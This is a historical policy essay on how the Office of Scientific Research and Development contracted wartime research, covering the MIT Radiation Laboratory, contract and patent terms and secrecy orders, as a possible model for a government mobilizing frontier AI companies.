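# The Office of Scientific Research and Development as a Model for Mobilizing AI Companies in Wartime

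## How the United States bought research during the Second World War

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the civilian agency through which the United States government organized science for the Second World War. It operated from June 1941 to December 1947 under Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation. OSRD did most of its research through contracts, under which the government paid a university or company to study a stated problem and report the results, but left the method to the researchers. The university or company kept its buildings, employees and management. Contractors developed microwave radar, the proximity fuze (a tiny radio set inside a shell that set off the charge near its target) and ways to mass-produce penicillin, and they did the early research on the atomic bomb.

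Before 1940, the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture (Gross and Sampat 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). Bush and his colleagues therefore had almost no precedent to follow.

### The committee of June 1940

In the spring of 1940 the United States was neutral, and its armed services spent little on new weapons. The Army's General Staff had halved research and development funding in 1936 because it believed the Army's weapons were good enough, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*. As chairman of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government body on which officers and civilians directed research on flight, Bush found that officers had little idea what scientists could offer them and that scientists had no idea what the officers needed. He discussed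 this with James Conant, the president of Harvard; Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences.

On 12 June 1940, as the German army advanced on Paris, Bush took President Roosevelt a proposal of six bullet points. Roosevelt approved it in ten minutes, according to Bush's institution, now called Carnegie Science. Bush had a draft act of Congress ready, but Roosevelt thought executive action would be quicker. On 27 June, with Roosevelt's approval, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was set up by the Council of National Defense, a committee of cabinet secretaries that the administration had revived a month earlier. The NDRC could sign contracts and had a share of the president's own funds, though Congress had not voted on its design. Critics called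 this an end run by a few scientists who wanted authority and money, and Bush later agreed that this "is exactly what it was."

The NDRC had eight members: Bush, Conant, Compton and Jewett, the Caltech physicist Richard Tolman, the commissioner of patents, a general and an admiral. At first they were also its entire staff. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the agency's official history, reports that some people thought Bush's guess of $5 million in spending for a year was very high. He soon asked for $10 million and got $6.5 million. At their first meeting, on 2 July, the members decided to leave development and production to the Army and Navy and pay outsiders to do the research.

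### The alternatives to a contract

Instead of paying outsiders, the government could have done the research in its own laboratories. Bush's draft bill would have let the committee build and run laboratories, but the final version left out that power. Planners also considered a series of large government laboratories, in Washington and elsewhere, staffed by scientists from universities and companies across the country. These would have taken time to build, drawn teachers away from the universities that trained new scientists, and held up research in industry.

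The services already had laboratories, such as the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, but Baxter thought them a poor base for expansion. The start of a war always threatened to swamp them with routine testing, and few outstanding scientists had joined them in peacetime because universities and companies offered better pay and more freedom. Bush also complained about the procurement officers who controlled military research. He told a congressional committee that their job was to secure a steady supply of standard weapons, and that new inventions upset both the standards and the schedule.

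Another option was to put scientists in uniform. The Army had done this with Conant in the previous war, and *Conant Prominent In U.S. Defense Research* (1940), from the Harvard student newspaper, lists his service as a lieutenant in the Sanitary Corps in 1917 and a major in the Chemical Warfare Service in 1918. Baxter argued that a chain of command suits military operations but hampers scientists, who make progress through consultation and discussion. His best evidence comes from Germany, which drafted thousands of scientists and released several thousand of them to laboratories only in 1943, too late to have much effect. But German research had other problems, including Hitler's order stopping basic work on radar from 1940 to 1942, so the case does not isolate the effect of putting scientists in uniform.

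American scientists on contract remained civilians, which occasionally hurt them. In June 1942 two Navy airships collided off New Jersey during a test of underwater flares, killing five scientists on OSRD work and seven servicemen. Universities paid the scientists, so the federal law that compensated the families of government employees did not cover their families. *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices* (Kline and Dexter, 2016) recounts how Bush had to ask Congress for a special act to compensate four of the families. Roosevelt signed it in March 1944.

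The government could also have taken over private laboratories and run them itself. The historian A. Hunter Dupree, quoted in the National Academy of Sciences history, thought this would have changed American science far more deeply than contracts did, even if the laboratories had been returned promptly after the war. OSRD gained legal means to do something like this in August 1942, when Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9218* (1942) authorized it to acquire or temporarily use any real property it judged necessary for the war, along with the equipment on the site. That wording fits a rocket range at least as well as a company's laboratory, so it is weak evidence that anyone meant to take laboratories. The government did seize plants in other parts of the economy, but OSRD continued to sign contracts.

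Speed was the strongest argument for contracting with universities, which already had the people and the apparatus. On 29 August 1940, less than two months after its first meeting, the NDRC approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions. Work was under way across the country by the start of the September term, before the legal paperwork was finished. University presidents wanted to keep their staffs together, and most scientists were happy to work on their own campuses. The committee went to universities before companies because it expected weapons orders to overload American industry.

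Jewett wrote in his January 1942 article *Science in the Defense Program* that contractors made no profit. A university usually received an extra 50 percent of the salaries it paid on a project, to cover its overhead, and an industrial laboratory received 100 percent because it paid taxes and had to run on commercial capital.

Bush's political convictions also shaped the contract system, since he disliked what he saw as the New Deal's taste for large bureaucracies. In *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (1994), the historian Larry Owens traces the system to an older, more conservative tradition in which government worked through private elites. Owens argues that it let Bush mobilize quickly but encouraged a spread of public-private arrangements that escaped civilian oversight after the war, to Bush's own disappointment. Owens's criticism is a useful check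 on the firsthand testimony about OSRD, much of which comes from the men who ran it and had policies to defend afterwards.

The plan to leave scientists at their home institutions also survived only in part. Radar and rocket research needed large teams near airfields and firing ranges, and the chemists found that they lost too much by working apart. Scientists moved to central laboratories by the hundreds, and by 1945 many professors were working full time on a campus where they had never taught. But the government did not take over the institutions, and a university still managed each of these laboratories under contract.

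### From the NDRC to OSRD

A year of work exposed gaps in the NDRC's remit. The Army and Navy were slow to turn research results into products factories could make. The committee had no good way to coordinate its projects with the services' own research, and it did no medical work. Bush proposed a larger body, and Roosevelt created OSRD on 28 June 1941 through *Executive Order 8807* (1941), a little over five months before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

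The order placed OSRD in the Executive Office of the President, with a director who answered to the president. Congress now supplied the money. The NDRC, under Conant, became OSRD's weapons branch and now recommended contracts to Bush. A new Committee on Medical Research, under the pharmacologist A. N. Richards, did the same for medicine. An Advisory Council brought Bush together with the heads of both committees, the chairman of NACA and representatives of the Army and Navy.

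Under the order, the director could sign agreements with individuals, universities and companies for "studies, experimental investigations, and reports", but could not make anyone accept one. Several companies refused the NDRC's first contract because of its patent terms, and the committee had to negotiate new ones.

Spending grew from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after. By the middle of 1946 the total had passed $536 million, which Gross and Sampat put at more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At its peak the agency had only about 1,500 people, 850 of them full-time paid employees. Many of the others were probably scientists whose employers lent them free of charge. Jewett counted about 500 such advisers and administrators at the start of 1942.

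The best count of OSRD's contracts is more than 2,500 up to the middle of 1946. It comes from Gross and Sampat, who compiled data on all of them from the agency's records in the National Archives. The total includes about 1,500 contracts from the NDRC, 570 from the medical committee and roughly 100 for research on atomic fission. Those three groups add up to only about 2,170, which may be why some publications give a count of about 2,200. Ten states received 90 percent of each branch's spending.

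By October 1941, OSRD research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, going by the directory *American Men of Science*. Gross and Sampat take these shares from a 1948 history by Irvin Stewart, the NDRC's executive secretary. "Involved" may include occasional advisers as well as scientists who had dropped all other work. Even so, the OSRD had reached most of the country's leading physicists while the United States was still at peace, though it could not compel scientists to take part.

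### Who chose the projects

An idea for a weapon could come from a scientist inside the NDRC, from the Army or Navy, or from an Allied government. One of the NDRC's specialist sections then turned it into a short proposal with a plan, a cost, a duration and a list of possible contractors. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests immediately.

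To find contractors, the staff relied on a survey from the summer of 1940, which people in the agency called "the Bible". Jewett had written to ask 725 colleges and universities about their scientists and equipment, and Conant had followed up with fifty of the best equipped. The staff looked for whoever could do the work well and soon, and gave little weight to cost or to spreading the money around. Contractors almost always began on a letter of intent, weeks or months before they signed a contract. In medicine, laboratories submitted their own proposals. Committees of the National Research Council, the Academy's advisory arm, gave each application a letter grade, and the medical committee usually followed their advice.

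Civilian scientists made most of the choices, but they needed the military's help to make them well. One or both services assigned each project a liaison officer, who passed on information, arranged field tests and, late in development, helped with the move to manufacturing. The results were uneven. Officers left for other duties just as they had learned the work. A physicist with an idea about aerial gunnery might find that one Navy bureau handled gun turrets and another supplied the gunsights. The Naval Research Laboratory regarded the NDRC as a competitor, and the Army's Ordnance Department wanted little help with tanks. From May 1942 Bush chaired a committee on new weapons under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which gave him some influence at a high level, although Baxter admits that the committee never had contact with the officers who planned operations.

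Direct access to Roosevelt helped Bush in these quarrels. He explained long afterwards that war research had needed an agency with large sums of money and the president's delegated authority, so that it could deal with the armed services independently. He seems to have asked for Roosevelt's help sparingly. When other groups were competing for control of medical research, he agreed to take it on only after being assured that the president would back him in any conflict between agencies.

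Bush also wrote, in a 1968 foreword to Baxter's book, that Roosevelt did not interfere with OSRD's work, whereas Churchill did interfere with British research. Bush was not a neutral witness, but Gross and Sampat agree that his access to Roosevelt and the president's trust probably gave him more room than other directors might have had. This protection depended on Roosevelt personally, since the executive order kept OSRD under the president's direction and he could have narrowed its independence at any time. Even with Roosevelt's support, Bush had lost the atomic bomb project to the Army by the middle of 1943.

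### The question for AI companies

The obvious candidates for similar treatment today are the frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that the model has learned and that determine how it responds to user input. The weights are a computer file, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, even without the company that made it.

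A government at war could sign contracts with these companies and leave their owners in charge of the staff, computers and weights, much as OSRD did with its contractors. It could also issue orders that the companies must legally accept, seize a company for the length of the war and pay compensation, or nationalize it by taking lasting ownership of the company or its key assets. Would it choose contracts, as Bush's group did in 1940?

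## The MIT Radiation Laboratory: how a research contract worked

OSRD committed more money to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology than to any other contractor, and about $100 million of it paid for the Radiation Laboratory. MIT ran the laboratory for the government from November 1940 to the end of 1945 and developed microwave radar there. The laboratory started with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000 people under the kind of loosely worded agreement that Bush's group had adopted in its first summer.

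### A British tube and a home for it

A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. The delay gives the distance of a ship or aircraft, and the angle of the beam gives its direction. A narrower beam gives the direction more precisely and picks up fewer stray echoes from the ground and the sea. Shorter waves give a narrower beam from an antenna of the same size, so microwaves (radio waves of 10 centimeters or less) could make radar accurate with a set small enough for an aircraft. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had radar by 1939, but their sets used longer waves because no tube could yet generate strong enough pulses of microwaves.

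In the summer of 1940 the NDRC set up a Microwave Committee under Alfred Loomis, a New York lawyer with a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park. A small group from MIT worked there that summer but could not get further without a tube that generated more powerful microwaves. British physicists had already built one, the cavity magnetron. In September a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought a magnetron to America, and two of its members showed it to people from Loomis's committee at Tuxedo Park on the last weekend of the month. Baxter thought it was the most valuable cargo ever shipped to the country.

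The British urged the Americans to set up one large laboratory with scientists from universities and industry, as Britain had done. On 18 October the Microwave Committee voted unanimously to recommend MIT. The NDRC had also considered the Carnegie Institution and Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the heads of all three candidates sat on the NDRC (Bush for Carnegie, Jewett for Bell and Compton for MIT). Baxter gives practical reasons for choosing MIT: the planners expected academic scientists to come more readily to a university, the sea and Boston's airport were close by for tests, and nearly twenty people at MIT had already worked on microwaves.

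### The terms of the contract

Research began on 10 November 1940, but MIT did not sign its contract until the following February. By 4 January the staff had a working radar set on an MIT roof that showed echoes from buildings across the Charles River. A month later they tracked a small plane out to two and a half miles.

Such delays were normal, because a letter of intent authorized the work ahead of the contract. A Caltech group developing an oxygen meter got such a letter in July 1941, with $4,250 to follow. By mid-February 1942 the group had done three-quarters of the work and was still waiting for the contract. The letters saved months, but universities had to trust the government to pay them.

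The contract set a date for the final report, but Irvin Stewart wrote that the committee deliberately kept the description of the task general. Bush explained why in a December 1945 letter to Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia, quoted in Larry Owens's *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*. Neither side knew what a project would find or how much it would cost, so a research contract could not contain specifications, and the government could not ask for competing bids or a bond against failure. A contractor that applied its skill to the problem and reported the results had met its obligations, and the government paid whether or not the research succeeded.

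Short contract periods made up for some of this looseness. Gross and Sampat report that a contract might run for six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work was going well. The government could hardly sue a laboratory for failing to invent something, so the choice of whether to renew was probably its strongest hold over a contractor.

The government reimbursed the contractor's costs and added a sum for overhead, normally a flat 50 percent for universities. That rate made more sense for twenty physicists than for a workforce of thousands, and MIT kept it only for its smaller contracts. MIT negotiated ceilings on the overhead it could claim, and it settled the total with the government at the end of the war through special overhead contracts.

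The rule against profit was based on the assumption that companies should earn their money from production, according to *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*, a March 1944 article in The Harvard Crimson that counted about 1,100 contracts then in force. Radio manufacturers could expect production orders because the armed services were about to spend billions on radar, but universities had no production to earn money from.

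Contractors also had to follow security rules. The planners chose the name "Radiation Laboratory" to hide what the staff were doing. Researchers in one NDRC division could learn about another division's work only as far as their own work required. The strictest rules applied to the group that studied how to jam German radar. The group received whatever the rest of the laboratory knew but could tell them nothing in return. Agreeing on workable channels for its intelligence took almost a year. Secrecy was looser among the radar staff themselves. Baxter describes two thousand or more of them attending an evening lecture on gun-control systems in a guarded auditorium.

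### What the government controlled

The government chose the problems. Loomis's committee began with three: a radar for night fighters, a precise radar for aiming antiaircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system that Loomis had conceived. The government also set the budget, decided what was secret and, under the short-form patent clause in MIT's contract, decided who would own the inventions. It had some power over the staff because an OSRD office handled draft deferments for contractors' employees, and hundreds of the laboratory's scientists were of draft age.

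The laboratory chose its methods and ran its own affairs. Its director, Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, worked with a steering committee made up largely of other physicists. The staff could also change direction. By the spring of 1941 the German air force had lost the Battle of Britain, so night-fighter radar was less urgent, and German submarines were sinking more ships. On 27 March the staff tried their night-fighter set over water, and soon afterwards it picked up a surfaced submarine three miles away. They adapted the set for searching the sea and put it on a destroyer, the USS *Semmes*, in May. By the end of the summer the Navy had ordered a production version from Raytheon, and it became one of the most widely used naval radars of the war. If the contract had been for a night-fighter radar built to a fixed specification, MIT would have had to renegotiate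 it before making this change.

OSRD could still reorganize the work. In 1942 it moved the jamming group to Harvard under a separate contract, partly for security. Some people in the NDRC wanted to divide the whole laboratory among several universities because they thought it had grown too large to run well. The NDRC refused because it thought this would make the work less efficient and harder to coordinate and keep secret.

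### From the laboratory to the factory

Under the original plan, the laboratory would build a rough working model, the Army or Navy would accept it, and a manufacturer would do the remaining work. DuBridge reported after the war that this had worked in very few cases. Few companies had the equipment or experience to make microwave parts, and those that did were busy with other war orders. They had to train engineers, obtain test instruments and find subcontractors.

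The companies therefore sent engineers to Cambridge to study a device, prepare drawings and help build prototypes before setting up a production line. Philco, a radio manufacturer in Philadelphia, started this practice in January 1943, and others followed. Sometimes the laboratory sent its own people to the factory instead. The manufacturer, the laboratory and the Army or Navy met often to agree on design, schedules and subcontractors. Dealing with more than a hundred industrial contractors took up a growing share of the laboratory's time.

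When the services could not wait for a factory, the laboratory and its model shop, the Research Construction Company, built radar sets themselves. They supplied about $25 million worth. One batch of seventeen was for long-range bombers, and the British received fourteen of the sets in the last five months of 1942, in time to hunt submarines in the Bay of Biscay.

By June 1943 the services had received nearly 6,000 radar sets designed by the laboratory and had ordered 22,000 more. By July 1945 they had taken delivery of $3 billion worth of radar of every kind. Baxter says the NDRC had a part in developing more than half of it, and the American Institute of Physics credits the laboratory with designing almost half of the radar used in the war. OSRD allocated $141 million to its radar division, so the research cost less than a tenth as much as the equipment that came out of it. The equipment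 orders help explain why companies would do research at cost. A government that wanted the same terms from AI companies would need to offer them an equivalent reward.

### Where the money went

The money went mainly to universities, and to a small number of them. Gross and Sampat give these totals for the largest contractors:

| Universities | Amount | Share of research spending | Companies | Amount | Share of research spending |
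|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% | Western Electric | $15.2 million | 3.3% |
| Caltech | $76.6 million | 16.6% | General Electric | $7.6 million | 1.6% |
| Harvard | $29.1 million | 6.3% | Radio Corporation of America (RCA) | $6.0 million | 1.3% |
| Columbia | $27.1 million | 5.9% | DuPont | $5.4 million | 1.2% |
| University of California | $14.6 million | 3.2% | Monsanto | $4.5 million | 1.0% |
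| Ten largest | $284.0 million | 61.5% | Ten largest | $57.8 million | 12.5% |

MIT, Caltech and Harvard together received 46 percent of the money, and each had a member on the NDRC (Compton, Tolman and Conant). The largest company contractor, Western Electric, was the manufacturing arm of AT&T, where Jewett, another NDRC member, was a vice president. Below the NDRC, Loomis's Microwave Committee included people from General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Bell Laboratories, and the first three companies were also among OSRD's ten largest company contractors.

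The spending was also concentrated geographically. Ten states received about 90 percent of it, and Massachusetts, California and New York alone received 74 percent of the NDRC's money. New York and Massachusetts also led in medical research.

Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat, was OSRD's main critic in Congress. He objected that its money went to big business and a handful of universities, and that small companies, independent inventors and less famous universities had no voice in the program. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) adds that he thought this slowed the development of technology during the war and concentrated the benefits afterwards. Witnesses told the Senate Military Affairs Committee that OSRD was leaving some of the country's research capacity unused.

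Stewart defended the concentration by writing that "the need for speed hung like a sword over the head of the Committee". The NDRC's leaders had expected to be criticized for it and accepted that.

This defense is fairly convincing for October 1940, when MIT already had people who understood microwaves. It is weaker for the later years, since most of the staff had come from elsewhere and MIT had to find two new buildings for them in 1942 alone. But the table overstates what MIT gained, because much of the money it received paid physicists from other universities. By 1943 about twenty other institutions, including Purdue, Georgia Tech and Kansas State, had smaller radar contracts of their own.

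Personal connections may have helped too. Gross and Sampat point out that Boston was not a center of the electronics industry in 1940 and think MIT's ties to Bush and Compton may have influenced the choice. Owens's notes on MIT's overhead cite a letter that Compton wrote to Stewart in March 1942, so a member of the awarding committee seems to have been involved in setting his own institute's terms. The choice of MIT was still sensitive in October 1945, when OSRD's legal division placed a paper on how it came about in a file called "Contract Policies Investigation". The men who ran the NDRC came from the institutions with the best-qualified laboratories, so the outcome alone cannot show whether they favored their own.

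### Closing the laboratory

The laboratory had begun some long-term projects in the belief that the war with Japan would last at least two years longer than the war in Europe. In June 1945 DuBridge wrote to Loomis about a program for the laboratory's future. One argument for keeping it open was that closure would suddenly release five hundred men under thirty, who would lose their draft deferments and go into the Army late, just when the country needed them to finish their scientific training.

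The government closed the laboratory anyway, in December 1945. MIT continued some of the laboratory's work from July 1946 in a new Research Laboratory of Electronics. The contract made the closure relatively simple, since the government had no seized company to return to its owners. The paperwork took longer, and in November 1947 OSRD still had fourteen employees and 260 contracts that it could not close because of patent questions.

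Other wartime laboratories stayed open with new funders. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory at Caltech and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, which had developed the proximity fuze, still exist. By the beginning of 1946 the Army and Navy had taken over about a quarter of OSRD's research program as it stood at the end of the war, and two-thirds of that share went to the Navy. Bush wanted a single program of weapons research under central control. In December 1945 he warned that it would be a catastrophe if the work became "an uncoordinated scramble between services".

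Owens traces the weakness of civilian oversight after the war to Bush's own contract system. After OSRD closed, the laboratories still existed and knew how to work for the government, and any agency with a budget could hire them.

Another explanation is that Congress spent five years arguing about Bush's proposal for one civilian agency to pay for research after the war. By the time it created the National Science Foundation in 1950, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over many of the remaining contracts. The two explanations fit together, since the contract system made it easy for other agencies to take over the work and the delay gave them time.

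### Effects on American industry up to 1970

In *America, Jump-Started* (*American Economic Review*, 2023), Gross and Sampat also studied how OSRD's spending affected the places that received it. Their working paper describes the method in detail. They matched 3,137 OSRD-funded patented inventions with all US patents granted from 1920 to 1979. They then divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard.

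They measured a cluster's exposure to OSRD as the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. Their main equation relates this share to the number of patents in each year from 1930 to 1970:

ln(patents in cluster *c*, year *t*) = *β*ₜ × ln(OSRD share of *c*) + *α*꜀ + *δ*ₜ + error

The term *α*꜀ controls for permanent differences between clusters, and *δ*ₜ controls for whatever affected the whole country in a given year. Each *β*ₜ then shows how far clusters with more OSRD work had pulled ahead by year *t*, relative to before the war.

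OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the result depends on how fast the clusters were already growing. Before 1940, clusters that later got more OSRD work were growing no faster than those that got less. Their patenting rose sharply during the war, fell back when it ended and then grew steadily for decades. A cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell almost to their earlier level, and by 1965 had climbed to more than ten times the prewar figure.

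Gross and Sampat tested several explanations for this growth. Patents that built directly on OSRD inventions account for little of it, and so do patents by the companies that had worked for OSRD. Postwar government research funding does not explain it either, since the effect was about as large in clusters that received little of that funding. They conclude that the wartime work attracted new companies and inventors, who then attracted others. Employment seems to have grown as well. In 1980, counties with wartime OSRD research in a given electrical industry had roughly 90 percent more employment in that industry, although Gross and Sampat have no prewar employment figures to compare.

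Some of their findings support Kilgore's complaint. The gains came entirely from the 5 percent of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s, and clusters with little OSRD work declined after the war. The study cannot measure how much of the growth had moved from somewhere else. It also compares places that received more or less OSRD money, all of it spent through contracts, so it cannot show whether government laboratories with the same budgets would have had the same effect.

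## Who owned the inventions: the two patent clauses and what they imply for AI models

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed term, seventeen years in the 1940s. Companies did research for OSRD at cost, so patents on the results were one of the few rewards they could get from a research contract. From 1940 until well after the war, companies, officials and members of Congress argued about who should own those patents.

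### The clause that companies refused

A clause in the NDRC's first contracts gave the committee sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own the patent, and several companies refused to sign. According to Gross and Sampat, the clause reflected a principle that the public should own the results of research it had paid for.

Irvin Stewart explained the companies' objections in his history of OSRD. The committee was asking leading companies to take their best people off their own projects and put them, at cost, on problems it had chosen. Much of this work was close to the companies' regular business and drew on know-how they had built up over years with their own money. The companies might later have made some of the inventions in their own programs. Others were minor adaptations of the companies' existing inventions, and the government's money had contributed little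 to them. Under the first clause, a company might lose the right to use such an invention in its own business while the government licensed its competitors.

The committee could not force the companies to accept. After long negotiations it wrote a new clause, known as the long form because of its length. The clause gave the contractor the first right to patent any invention made under the contract. In return the government got a permanent, free license to make and use the invention for military, naval and national defense purposes.

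The NDRC had also tried and failed to get a license covering every government use. As a result, the Navy could use a patented radio part without paying a royalty, but a civilian agency such as the Weather Bureau had no such right.

### Which contracts used which clause

The committee kept its original wording, now called the short form, for some contracts. The atomic bomb project used both clauses, so the Army's official history of the project's patents, Manhattan District (1946), gives the terms of each.

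| | Long-form clause | Short-form clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned an invention | The contractor, if it applied for a patent | Whoever the government's contracting officer chose, normally the government |
| License | The government had a free license for defense purposes | The contractor had no right to a license, but the officer could grant one |
| Duty to report | The contractor reported every invention | The contractor reported every invention |
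| If the contractor did not apply for a patent | Ownership passed to the government, and the contractor kept a limited free license | The contractor had no say. If the government decided not to apply, the atomic project let the contractor do so, subject to a government license |
| Main users | Almost all companies and about half of the university contracts | Large university programs, medical research and, from 1942, the uranium contracts |

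The choice depended mainly on what each side contributed to the work. The NDRC used the short form where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training, as it did for radar at MIT, rockets at Caltech and submarine detection at Columbia. Officials expected such contracts to produce basic inventions, and they expected to give the contractor a good deal of technical information the government already had. In medicine the short form caused little argument because most researchers disapproved of patents on publicly funded work.

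Kreeger's *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research* reports that the government took full ownership of inventions under about a third of OSRD's contracts, but those contracts accounted for two-thirds of the money, more than $325 million. Most of that money went to universities. OSRD-funded research produced nearly 8,000 inventions and about 3,000 patents, but Gross and Sampat do not break these totals down by clause. The atomic project gives some idea of how many inventions came under public ownership, because the government wanted to control almost every invention made there. By the end of 1946 the project's patent staff had recorded at least 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications.

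Under the short form, officials decided ownership one invention at a time, and they could let a contractor keep some rights to an invention that grew out of its earlier know-how. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that took over the atomic project, turned this idea into standard terms for companies that did development work along with production. The government took ownership, but a company adapting its own standard products kept at least the sole license, with the right to sublicense, in every field outside atomic energy. A company that had needed more secret information from the government kept at least a nonexclusive license in those fields, so others could have one too. Under the more generous terms, a pump maker that designed a better seal for a uranium plant could have remained the only company selling the seal to oil refineries.

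Companies bargained for both more and fewer patent rights. General Electric asked to keep ownership of any invention that was not important to the project, though it later accepted the standard clauses for most of its work. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, insisted on having no patent rights from that contract and no duty to report inventions. Other contractors had some incentive to report, because they could not get their final payment until the patent staff had cleared the contract, which required someone to certify that the laboratory notebooks contained no unreported inventions. The staff had examined 6,305 notebooks by the end of 1946.

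### Public money and private patents

Senator Kilgore, who had attacked OSRD for concentrating its money, also objected to its patent terms. His 1943 bill would have created a federal office to own and license every invention from federally supported research since the declaration of a national emergency in 1941. It would also have made companies share technical information from their own laboratories. Industry, many scientists and the armed services opposed the bill, and it failed. At Kilgore's 1945 hearings, Horace Gray, a dean at the University of Illinois, said that leaving such patents to companies amounted to "public taxation for private privilege".

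The critics had strong evidence about who benefited. Kreeger reports that between 1940 and 1944 the federal government paid about $1 billion to almost 2,000 companies for research and development. The 68 largest received two-thirds of that money, and the top ten more than a third. The companies kept the patents under nearly all of these contracts. The War Department took ownership of the patents under only 37 of about 11,500 research contracts, and the Navy apparently under none of about 2,350. OSRD was much stricter than either, mainly because it did so much of its research at universities.

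In 1946, when the Senate was considering who should own atomic inventions, Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado said that a company without government work could complain that its taxes had paid to put a rival ahead of it.

In May 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark recommended that the government take all rights to inventions made under its research contracts and open them to everyone without charge. He allowed one exception, for emergencies in which no qualified contractor would accept these terms. A company could then keep the commercial rights to inventions to which it had already made a substantial contribution of its own, but it would have to give the government a free license and put each invention to adequate use within a set time.

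Bush had seen an early version of the plan, and in November 1945 he sent the Justice Department his objections (Office of Scientific Research and Development, 1945). He wrote that an independent company differed from a government employee because it often brought know-how and a large investment of its own to the work, and that OSRD could not have achieved what it did if such a rule had existed in 1940. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, had made a similar case in September. "The Government cannot effectively obtain research or development by compulsion," he wrote. He expected companies to refuse such contracts or to charge for all the know-how they would be giving up. In January 1947 the War Department told President Truman that the plan would wreck its research program, but it offered to seek ownership of inventions from universities and research organizations that had no commercial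 patents to protect.

Kreeger argued that companies would have accepted less favorable patent terms. He had been a Justice Department lawyer and had edited Clark's report, so he was defending its conclusions. He wrote that for about six months before April 1945, the Army's Quartermaster Corps had asked for ownership as a matter of policy and got it in about half of its development contracts, even though other parts of the Army and Navy were offering contractors better terms. In 1942, virtually all the atomic contractors had agreed to give up ownership of inventions made under their contracts, including those they had already made. OSRD had also paid universities the same overhead rate whether or not they kept the patents.

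This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Quartermaster Corps gave up the clause in the other half of its contracts, dropping it whenever a contractor raised a convincing objection. The atomic contractors had no commercial atomic business to protect. The overhead rates show little about companies, because almost no company gave up its patents to OSRD. The 1940 refusals are better evidence, because the companies turned down real contracts.

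Kreeger also suggested that if the most experienced company refused, the government could hire the second best. He reasoned that the first company would probably finish its own work anyway and that the competition would help both. This assumes the government has time to let a weaker company catch up.

Another dispute was over whether anyone would develop an invention that all companies were free to use. Bush thought some inventions needed an exclusive license, because a company would not pay for development if its rivals could copy the result. The best test came from the Alien Property Custodian, who held enemy patents seized during the war. Between 1942 and 1945 he offered free, nonexclusive licenses to some 22,000 inventions and issued about 1,800. Only seven applicants asked for exclusive rights, and none completed the application. This is fair evidence that companies will use existing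 inventions without exclusive rights, but not that they would take research contracts on those terms.

Truman did not impose Clark's policy. Clark himself advised waiting for a better moment, and each agency continued with its own rules.

### Secrecy orders

A company could not always use an invention it owned. In July 1940 Congress authorized the Patent Office to keep an invention secret, and to hold back the patent, if publishing it might harm public safety or defense. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) describes the process. Examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from the War Department, OSRD and two other agencies, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for a secrecy order. The applicant could not appeal. Anyone who disclosed the invention risked losing the patent, a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. The applicant could offer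 the invention to the government and ask for payment once the patent was granted. A separate law let the government use a patent without the owner's consent, as long as it paid compensation.

By 14 June 1945 the Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, covering about one in every 25 applications. It lifted most of them together on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

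The orders kept inventions secret, as Congress intended. Gross found that new technical terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or publications until after the war. But companies that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the change lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. The effect was strongest among companies with no part in the war research program and weaker among large firms. Later inventors were also less likely to build on patents that had stayed secret for a long time. One order forbade National Cash Register to pursue a patent application in Britain, even though the company would lose its rights there if it didn't.

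The Patent Office still issues secrecy orders under a 1951 law, now for a year at a time with a right of appeal. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. These orders apply only to patent applications, so the office cannot issue one for a training method that an AI company keeps to itself and never tries to patent.

### From the long form to present law

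After the war, the agencies that took over government research divided along much the same lines as OSRD's two clauses. *The Government Patent Register* (Gross and Sampat, 2024) describes "title" agencies, which kept ownership as under the short form, and "license" agencies, which left it to the contractor as under the long form. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior were title agencies, while the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation were license agencies. Some agencies had no policy, which in practice let contractors keep everything.

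The Defense Department's choice mattered most because it paid for so much of the work. According to *Patent Practices of the Department of Defense* (Brennan, 1961), a report to a Senate subcommittee, the department was supplying about half of the $12 billion spent on research and development in the United States by 1961. The department normally took only a free license for government use, and contractors kept the exclusive commercial rights. The subcommittee's chairman, John McClellan, asked whether Congress should extend this policy to other agencies or replace it with public ownership. He also mentioned a Federal Aviation Agency arrangement that let the government recover its research costs from the contractor's commercial profits.

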